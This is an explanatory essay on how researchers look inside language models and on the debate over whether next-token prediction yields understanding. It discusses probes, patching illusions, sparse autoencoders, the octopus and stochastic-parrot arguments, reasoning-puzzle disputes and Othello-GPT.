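# Hidden capabilities in language models: the evidence from inside transformers and from other architectures

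## Next-token prediction and how researchers look inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece, or token. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeatedly picking a likely token, adding it to the text and running the network again. Most of the network's training consists of this kind of prediction, and people disagree about what else it learns in the process.

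Three claims recur in the disagreement, and people often confuse them. The first is that language models contain structure beyond the surface statistics of words, such as an internal record of where the pieces stand in a board game. The second is that models have abilities that their outputs do not show. The third is that other kinds of network can do things that prediction-trained models cannot. Someone can accept any of these claims without accepting the others. For example, a network might keep an accurate record of a chess board and play exactly as well as that record permits, in which case it would have internal structure but no hidden ability.

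The claims also need different evidence. To show structure, researchers have to find the property in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while it runs) and show that the output depends on what they found. To show a hidden ability, they have to show that the same model scores low in ordinary testing but higher with better prompts, a little extra training or a direct reading of the activations. Neither result bears on other architectures. For that, researchers need to compare two systems that differ in architecture and as little else as possible, with the same data and computing budget, and many published comparisons don't meet this standard.

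### The prediction objective

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The simplest way to predict the next token is to count. An n-gram model tallies how often each run of n words occurs in a body of text, then uses the tallies to compute how likely a word is after the n−1 words before it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of "The best pet is a", where the model compares how often "dog" and "cat" came next. The model cannot apply these counts to "The nicest animal to keep at home is a", which shares almost no run of words with the first phrase. Beckmann and Queloz set out to rebut the deflationary view that modern language models still essentially predict from such counts, at enormous scale.

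A neural language model stores no table of counts. It has adjustable numbers, its weights, often many billions of them, and training changes the weights so as to reduce a quantity called the loss:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

Here x₁ to xₜ are the tokens so far, p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and the sum runs over all positions in the text. For example, if each word is one token, a model might give the last three words of "The bridge is in San Francisco" probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11, so the loss over these words is 2.41. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.09, the model's probability for the three words together, given the words before them, and −log 0.09 is also 2.41. A lower loss means that the model gave a higher probability to the text that people wrote.

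Most of the loss in this example comes from "San", the word that depends on which bridge the text is about. If an earlier sentence mentioned the Golden Gate, a model whose activations registered that fact could raise the probability of "San" to 0.8, and the loss would fall to 1.02. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so it would be the same whether the model got them from a memorised sentence, word counts or an internal representation of the bridge. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the objective alone which of these a trained model uses.

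### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models use an architecture called the transformer. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) discusses an example of what it has to do. After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", to agree with "keys", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

The network first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector, or list of numbers. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study because it is small, each embedding has 768 numbers. At this stage, the vector for "keys" is the same in every sentence. It becomes the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to.

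Each layer adds to the vector at every position twice, first through attention and then through a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. At "cabinet", an attention head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions. A head that puts most of its weight on "keys" can bring the information "plural subject" to "cabinet", where the model predicts the next word. The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector (to 3,072 numbers in GPT-2 Small), applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down to the original size.

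After the final layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by their total gives the probabilities, so the difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. If the logit for "are" is 3.5 higher than the logit for "is", then "are" is about 33 times as likely under the model. Much of the evidence from inside models consists of changes in such a difference.

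### Pretraining and post-training

The training described so far is called pretraining. It uses websites, books, articles and code, often trillions of words in total. The result is what Millière and Buckner call a base model, which continues text well but doesn't reliably follow instructions. In post-training, companies fine-tune the base model on selected prompts with good responses, then on people's rankings of competing responses. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader or an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

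In those later stages, the model produces much of the text itself, and the training signal is a score rather than the next token in an existing document. A deployed chatbot has therefore not been trained only to imitate existing text, so the premise that "it was only ever trained to predict the next word" is false. Millière and Buckner see a second mistake in arguments built on that premise, which is to treat a system's training objective as a full description of what the system does. They call this the redescription fallacy, and it would be a mistake even for a pure base model. Pointing it out does not show that any model reasons, and whether training on text can give words their meaning is a separate dispute.

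### Architecture, objective and procedure

One system may outperform another because of its architecture, its training objective or its test-time procedure, which is how people use the trained network to produce an answer. Some well-known alternatives to the standard language model vary in which of these three they change.

| System | Architecture | Training objective | Test-time procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
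| Standard language model | Transformer | Predict the next token | Write one token after another |
| State-space language model | A state of fixed size, updated at each token, replaces attention | Usually the same | Usually the same |
| Diffusion language model | Usually still a transformer | Restore tokens that training has masked or corrupted | Fill in many positions over several passes |
| Chain of thought | Same | Same | Write out intermediate steps before the answer |

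The separation between architecture, objective and procedure is not perfect. A diffusion model has a different training objective, which also requires a different procedure for generating text. Asking an existing model to think step by step changes only the procedure, but a developer who trains the model by rewarding successful reasoning changes the objective too. Comparing a state-space model with a transformer trained on the same data comes closest to testing architecture alone.

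### Probes, interventions and autoencoders

The most direct way to look for a property inside a network is to train a probe. Researchers run the model on sentences labelled, for example, by whether the subject is singular or plural, and save the activations at one layer. They then train a small classifier to recover the label from those activations and test it on new sentences. The most common kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activations, which amounts to finding a direction that separates the labels. The best-known example recovers board positions from Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of moves. The logit lens, a related method that needs no training, applies the model's own output matrix to an intermediate layer, as though the computation had ended there.

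These readings are correlational. A model's activations may encode whether the subject is singular or plural without affecting its choice of verb. Interventions test whether there is an effect by changing an activation while the model runs. In ablation, researchers remove something from the activations. Millière and Buckner cite Lasri and colleagues (2022), who erased information about grammatical number and found that the model's subject–verb agreement got worse. In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the residual stream at varying strengths and observe how the text changes.

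Patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but insert the saved activation at the same component. If the model now predicts "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component matters for recalling where landmarks are. Researchers can patch a whole layer or a single direction within it.

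For both probes and patches, researchers must already have a property in mind. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find the properties without naming them in advance. Individual neurons are poor candidates, since one neuron may respond both to plural nouns and to comments in Python code. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap by rebuilding each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

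x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction, fᵢ(x) is how strongly it is active on this input (zero or more), and b is a constant vector. In the version used in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the fᵢ(x), which pushes most of them to zero. People, or another language model, then read the texts on which a direction is active and name it.

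An attribution graph describes how features contribute to one particular answer. Researchers first replace the model's MLPs with transcoders, which approximate the MLPs' computation using sparse features. They then draw a graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, and its edges show how much each feature contributes to later features and finally to a logit. For example, an edge might run from a "plural subject" feature to a "plural verb" feature. The graph describes a substitute for the original network, and the usual method holds the attention weights fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why a head attended where it did. Researchers therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the original model.

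### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The standard example of a named feature is one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues found it in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature came from the largest. Fewer than 300 features were active on any given token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

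Sensitivity means that the feature is active when the input is about the bridge. Anthropic reported that the feature responded to English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek text about the bridge, and also to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

A feature for bridges in general would pass that test too, so the feature must also be specific, meaning that it should be active only when the text is about this bridge. Templeton and colleagues had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations matched the description. The strongest activations were all close matches, while weaker ones included text about other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's own ratings class the median text that activates the feature as "irrelevant" to the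 bridge. The name therefore describes the feature's strongest activations but leaves out most of its activity.

To test whether the feature affects the model's output, the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude ordinarily answers that it is an AI and has none. With the feature turned up, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its towers and cables, as Beckmann and Queloz recount. The direction therefore affects the output rather than merely correlating with it. But ten times the maximum is far above anything that occurs in normal use, so the result is better evidence of what the direction can do to the output than of what the feature contributes at ordinary strength.

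### When a probe measures itself

A probe is itself a trained model, so it can learn a task that the network under study has not solved. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They tested it on ELMo, an earlier language model built on recurrent networks, using part-of-speech tagging, where every word gets one of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The language model cannot have learned these tags, so the probe can predict them only by memorising them word by word.

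A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags but only 71.2% on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 4.5 points for the larger probe and 26.0 for the linear one. On a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the larger probe scored slightly higher on the control (93.0%) than on real grammar (92.3%).

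*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this check because the control task always gives a word such as "love" the same tag, though it is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. The best model for that task only memorises, so the task is an odd way to test for grammar. The objection is right about what selectivity measures, but sceptics about probes are worried about this very capacity to memorise. A sound probe can also pass a control of this sort easily. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes read parity with at least 99.97% accuracy from networks trained on symbol sequences, while control probes, whose labels had been shuffled between sequences, stayed within 0.2 points of the 50% baseline.

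Another comparison keeps the correct labels but replaces the trained network's weights with random ones. Suppose a probe on a trained model's activations classifies 1,000 balanced film reviews as positive or negative with 95% accuracy, 45 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Researchers then train an identical probe on activations from the random network, using the same reviews. If that probe scores 90%, 40 of the 45 points don't depend on anything the model learned.

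An untrained network can do so well because random weights still map different words to different vectors, and the probe can learn from its labelled examples that the vector for "terrible" goes with bad reviews. Training added 5 points, or 50 reviews out of 1,000. That difference is probably real, since its standard error is about 1.2 points if the two probes' errors are independent. With only 100 reviews, the standard error would be 3.7 points and the difference could easily be noise. If the untrained network had scored 55%, the same 95% would have been good evidence that training had made sentiment easy for a probe to read.

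*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe on an untrained, randomly initialised BERT, Google's language model of 2018, predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" activity using the statistics then in common use. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes that error. It does not help when a result is well above chance but typical of a random network, so the experiment must also include an untrained model for comparison.

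### Autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia models, an open family ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, and the score measured how well a language model could use that description to pick out the tokens on which the feature was active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained models.

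Features in random networks tended to respond to one token or a handful, whereas those in trained networks spread over more tokens in deeper layers, as one would expect if they had become more abstract. The usual score is as high for a feature that is active on the word *bridge* as for one that a network had to learn. There is some reason to think the Golden Gate feature was learned, because random weights contain nothing that would connect the bridge's Japanese name to a photograph of it.

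In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact but restricted the autoencoder's training, freezing some of its parts at random values or keeping them close to where they started. These versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of causal editing. The loosest restriction still let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so that version was not entirely random. Their synthetic experiment is stronger evidence that an autoencoder can rebuild activations well from the wrong parts. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, and in the more realistic setting three of the four autoencoder types recovered only 7 to 9% of those directions while explaining 71% of the variance. The features an autoencoder finds are therefore candidates, and each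 needs its own evidence.

### What interventions can hide or create

Ablation can miss a component that matters. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes "emergent self-repair", in which other parts of a model take over the function of a part that researchers have switched off. Some models also contain several groups of components that do the same job. If an ablation has no effect, the component may be idle or other components may be doing its job.

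Patching can also fail in the opposite direction, by making an unused pathway look like the real one. Makelov and colleagues show how with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, so its output equals x. The first hidden value has no connection to the output and the second is always zero, so only the third carries x to the output.

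One run has x = 1 and hidden values (1, 0, 1), and another has x = 5 and hidden values (5, 0, 5). A patch from the second run into the first, restricted to the direction (1, 1, 0), changes the first two values by equal amounts. Those values differ between the runs by 4 and 0, so the patch adds 2 to each, and the hidden values become (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the third value. In unpatched runs, only the third value carries the signal to the output, yet this patch leaves it unchanged. The patch uses variation in the first value, which is disconnected from the output, to activate the normally dormant second value.

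Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. Given "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should predict "Mary", and part of the mechanism tracks which name came first. They patched between versions with the names in either order and measured how much the patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. Patching an entire MLP layer gave −8%, a slight increase in that preference. Patching one direction in that layer, which they had trained to produce the effect, gave a 46.7% reduction. This fell to 13.5% once they removed the part of the direction that had no connection to the output. The same check on a direction in the residual stream lowered its effect much less, from 140.7% to 127.5%.

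Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the cases found in practice are artifacts of how Makelov's team trained and evaluated its directions. The toy network gives the first point some support. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that rotating the axes of its hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one. They base their argument on real transformers, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

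A later paper, *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), avoids the dispute over which direction is faithful by asking how large an effect part of a state should have. It proves that the effects of patching a state's perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the toy network the sum is exact. Patching the diagonal direction raises the output by 4, patching the third value raises it by 4, and patching the remaining direction, (1, −1, 0), lowers it by 4. The total is 4, the same as the effect of a full patch.

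By this standard, even the successful residual-stream direction in GPT-2 Small had an inflated effect, since patching the full residual stream at that point gave only 123.6%, less than the direction alone. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of this excess to how researchers train the directions. A common method keeps rewarding a direction for having a larger effect on the output. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, this method produced directions just before the output that had three times the effect of swapping the entire input. When they trained the directions to match the full effect and changed nothing else, the directions' effects fell back close to that level across fourteen models.

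## Arguments from meaning and from performance

Probes and interventions can show that a model has internal structure. Some critics think that no such structure could amount to understanding if the model learned it from text alone. Other arguments, both for and against understanding, start from what the models can and cannot do.

### The octopus test

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the intent that a speaker can use it to convey. "Open the window!" is a form, and the intent behind it concerns a window, which is not a piece of language. To understand an expression is to recover the intent from it. Their argument then runs:

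1. Meaning connects linguistic form to something outside language.
2. A model trained only to predict strings has access only to form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information for a learner to work out the connection.
4. Therefore such a model cannot learn meaning.

Most of the disagreement is over whether form carries too little information, and Bender and Koller defend that premise with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

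The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often replied to similar messages. Finally, a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus can't offer anything useful. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!"

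The story supports two different claims. The first is that the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" means, which follows from the definition because it has never connected the word to coconuts. The second is a prediction that its replies will eventually go wrong. Bender and Koller predict this because people keep coming up with new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that memorising pairs is the only way to produce good replies from form. An octopus that had read millions of messages about ropes, sticks and animals might have worked out which things bend, which are sharp and which frighten bears, without seeing any of them.

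Today's chatbots can answer the bear question sensibly, but this doesn't clearly refute Bender and Koller, who limited their claim to systems trained only on string prediction. Companies also train chatbots on people's ratings and often on images, and Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get some meaning from data that go beyond form. They even grant that a learner could in principle get the meaning of Java from code that includes unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with its expected outputs, provided the learner's developers had equipped it to recognise the tests. This concession may extend to ordinary text, which also contains many problems followed by solutions and actions followed by their results.

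The claim about definitions is harder to test. Millière and Buckner describe two main replies. Some philosophers hold that a speaker can refer to a person while knowing almost nothing about them, because the speaker's use of the name traces back through other speakers to that person. A model trained on those speakers' text might inherit the connection. But in Saul Kripke's original account, a speaker must intend to use the name as others did, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Other philosophers locate meaning in a concept's relations to other concepts. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful even though no such machine exists, and text contains plenty of evidence about such relations. However, Ned Block, who developed a version of this view, also required links to perception and action.

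Experiments on activations will not settle which theory of meaning is right. The answer matters less than it seems to for understanding what models learn from prediction training, because a model could lack meaning in Bender and Koller's sense and still contain an accurate, usable account of how ropes behave.

### Stochastic parrots and the lookup table

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Much of the paper concerns the environmental and financial costs of large models and the biases they pick up from their data. Its argument about understanding is short:

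1. A language model joins sequences of words using information about how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning".
2. People who read fluent text assume that someone meant something by it, and they supply the meaning themselves.
3. Therefore the fluency of a model's text is not evidence that the model understands it.

This conclusion is weaker than the slogan people took from it. If fluency is poor evidence of understanding, we need better evidence, but it doesn't follow that the model understands nothing. The claim that the model joins words by likelihood is also about what happens inside the network, and the fact that the training data were text doesn't establish it.

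Block had made a more general argument about behaviour in 1981, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He imagined a machine, now often called Blockhead, that converses by searching an enormous table:

1. A typed conversation of limited length can go only finitely many ways, so a table could in principle contain a sensible reply at every point in every one of them.
2. A machine that looked up its replies in this table would converse as well as an intelligent person.
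3. The machine would not be intelligent, since it only searches a list that other people wrote.
4. Therefore intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence, which also depends on how the behaviour comes about.

Block's argument was aimed at the Turing test rather than at neural networks. His conclusion is a good reason to look inside models, but it gives no reason to think that they are lookup tables. Even if a conversation had only ten sensible next tokens at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of 100 tokens, which is too many for any model to store, since the observable universe has only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Millière and Buckner add that language models can memorise only a limited amount and demonstrably produce text that is not in their training data.

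Millière and Buckner also discuss a more modest and more plausible sceptical view, that models interpolate, doing well on problems that resemble their training examples and failing on others. Unlike the lookup table, interpolation is physically possible, and it would explain why small changes to a familiar puzzle can make a model fail.

### What good prediction requires

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that knowing a model's training objective tells us little about how the model meets it. Beckmann and Queloz cite their paper and describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) that shows this within a single training run. The researchers trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. The network soon got every training example right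 but did badly on sums it hadn't seen, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers.

After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. The network had learned to treat the numbers as rotations around a circle, which gives the right remainder. It already answered every training example correctly before this rise, so its answers to those examples could not have shown which method it was using. The change depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours compact solutions.

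Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has given the best-known argument that prediction requires understanding. In a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, he asked his audience to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues, in which the detective names the murderer on the last page. Sutskever argued that a model must follow the story to predict that name, so its understanding of the text must improve as its predictions do.

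Suppose that a detective novel has five suspects and a model gives each a probability of 0.2. Its loss on the murderer's name is 1.61, while a model that had solved the case with certainty would have a loss of zero. A model that uses none of the clues but has learned that novelists avoid the obvious suspect might give the murderer a probability of 0.6. That would reduce the loss to 0.51, which is about two thirds of the possible improvement. If the novel is famous, the model may also have seen the murderer's name in a review.

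The incentive to solve the case is also small. The name is one token in a novel of perhaps 100,000, so solving the mystery lowers the average loss per token by less than 0.00002. Grammar and recurring names affect many more tokens. A model could therefore reach a very low average loss and still be bad at mysteries.

Sutskever's argument is thus about what a perfect predictor would have to get right, and trained models are not perfect. Even for a perfect predictor, the argument needs a limit on the predictor's size, because an unlimited lookup table could include the last page of every possible novel. With a limit, storing a method often takes less room than storing all the answers, as in the addition experiment. More formal versions of the argument exist, but this one gives us only a reason to look for understanding in trained models, not evidence that it is there.

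### Three kinds of understanding, mixed with shortcuts

Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as grasping connections and distinguish three tiers of it. Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as Marie Curie being a physicist, and includes tracking facts that change, as Othello-GPT does with its board. Principled understanding replaces a store of separate answers with one procedure that produces them all, as the addition network did.

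This definition of understanding differs from Bender and Koller's, so evidence for the three tiers does not refute the octopus argument. It does count against the view that a language model contains only word statistics. However, the evidence varies in strength. The clearest case of principled understanding comes from a tiny network that only did modular addition. For a full-sized model, Beckmann and Queloz cite a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that tracks how close the text is to the end of a line.

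They also distinguish crystallised understanding, which a model acquires in training, from fluid understanding, which it needs to find a new principle while solving a problem. Their evidence that models are weak at fluid understanding came mainly from the ARC-AGI puzzles, on which newer models have since scored far higher.

Simpler mechanisms operate alongside the three tiers. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of memorised passages, shallow shortcuts and general procedures that run in parallel. They cite an experiment by Merullo and colleagues (2025), who measured how much small changes to different parts of a model's weights raised its loss, averaged over many inputs. Weights that store one memorised passage strongly affect the loss on that passage but barely affect it elsewhere, so their average effect is small. When the researchers removed the components with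 small average effects, the model largely lost its ability to recite text word for word and to answer factual questions from memory. It mostly kept its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions about a text in the prompt.

These mechanisms can also conflict. Researchers have found a circuit that handles syllogisms by their logical form, but other parts of the model respond to what the sentences are about and can override it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that apples are fruits. Millière and Buckner cite work by Lampinen and colleagues (2024), who found that language models, like people, reason more accurately when the logical answer is also the believable one.

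People sometimes fall back on shortcuts too, so an occasional lapse can't by itself show that a model has no understanding. Beckmann and Queloz think people differ from models in being able to notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler explanation. They also think you can't tell from a correct answer whether it came from a general procedure or from a collection of shortcuts that happened to agree.

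### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Test scores can therefore mislead in either direction. Bender and Koller give an early example of a score that was too high. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of whether it could follow arguments, until Niven and Kao (2019) added versions of the questions in which one part was negated. Certain words then no longer served as clues to the right answer, and BERT's accuracy fell to chance. A model can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested, and critics made this objection to a widely read paper from Apple.

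In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave four puzzles to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. The other two puzzles involve jumping checkers and stacking blocks. The researchers could make each puzzle harder by adding pieces, and a simulator checked every move.

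On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, but once the puzzles passed a certain size, both kinds solved almost none. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. The Apple researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' ability to reason generally.

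Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as its first author. He later described it as a joke that had got out of hand and acknowledged errors in it, but it made two objections that deserve an answer. Lawsen argued that the solutions to the largest puzzles were too long for the models to write out. He also pointed out that the Apple team had counted models as failing some River Crossing puzzles that were impossible, since six or more pairs can never get across in a boat with three seats.

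The length objection is only partly right. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks. At ten tokens a move, that is about 10,000 tokens, and the models could use up to 64,000. Length alone would prevent a complete answer only at about 13 disks or more, but accuracy had collapsed by about ten.

However, longer answers also give a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently, will solve five disks in 97% of attempts and ten disks in 36%. At 99% per move, its success rate is 73% for five disks and about 1 in 29,000 for ten. Accuracy can therefore collapse even if the model is equally reliable on every move. If the models already knew the method and were failing to carry it out, this would also explain why giving them the algorithm didn't help. Lawsen reported that models could write a short program to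 solve 15 disks. That shows they knew the algorithm, but they may have memorised it, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise.

River Crossing is better evidence for the sceptics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a five-disk Tower of Hanoi in 31 moves but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. The model therefore didn't fail because the solution was too long or the puzzle was impossible. The Apple researchers suggested that it had seen few examples of River Crossing in training, and the interpolation view would predict failure on an unfamiliar puzzle.

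A follow-up by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, supported each side in part. When models could solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, which eased the length problem, they still went wrong at around eight disks. But they solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when the puzzles had solutions. These large puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because a boat with four seats can carry any number of pairs across by repeating one routine. Together, the results show that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long or unfamiliar procedures in writing, but not that they weren't reasoning at all.

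### Research mathematics in 2026

Models have since succeeded at much harder problems. In July 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems in June 2026. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, and Epoch then declared the tier saturated. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, so the score is weaker evidence against memorisation than the same score would be on problems the company had never seen.

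Open problems avoid this difficulty, because nobody has published a solution to memorise. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unnamed internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and that most results came from one fixed procedure, each using about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI released only the results it judged worth publishing, so the manuscripts don't show how often the model fails. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem in theoretical computer science.

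Mathematicians have not yet confirmed most of this. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. According to the same article, a company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. About 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Lean can confirm that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but people still have to check that the statement matches the problem the manuscript claims to solve and that nobody had solved that problem before.

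Even a few surviving proofs would rule out simple lookup, since the model could not have retrieved an answer no one had written down. We would still not know how the model found them. It may have used general procedures or recombined many familiar techniques, as human mathematicians also do. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families of results, but written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced an answer. Millière and Buckner cite studies in which the logical validity of a model's reasoning had surprisingly little to do with whether its answer was right, and in which training on nonsensical reasoning sometimes improved performance.

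These results also don't show how much of the models' performance is due to next-token prediction. Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning, and they can work on one problem for hours, sometimes with tools such as a programming environment. To separate these contributions, researchers would have to give the base model and the finished model the same problems, tools and amount of computation. Outsiders cannot run that comparison on OpenAI's mathematics model because the company has not released or named it, or published its prompts.

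## World models learned from game moves, routes and text

Outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's mathematics model, but they can train a small transformer on a world simple enough that they know its state at every step, such as a board game. A list of moves doesn't show the board, but the board determines which moves are legal. Researchers can therefore check whether a network trained only on such lists has learned to represent where the pieces are.

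### Othello-GPT

Othello is a game for two players, one with black discs and the other with white, on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can alter several squares and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which already hold discs when the game starts. The embeddings were initially random, so the network began with no information about which squares were neighbours, or even that there was a board. One version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000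 championship games.

In new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the network had memorised its games, Li and colleagues retrained it without one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games it could not have seen was still 0.02%.

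They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The lowest error rate for linear probes was 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% for a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got down to 1.7%, compared with 25.4% at best on the random network.

The random network's score can be explained by a probe that detects which squares have discs but guesses their colours. Whether a square has a disc depends only on whether its token has already appeared. Discs cover about 53% of the squares on average, so guessing their colours would give an error rate of about 26.5%, almost exactly the random network's. Training therefore seems to have added the harder part, keeping track of the colours.

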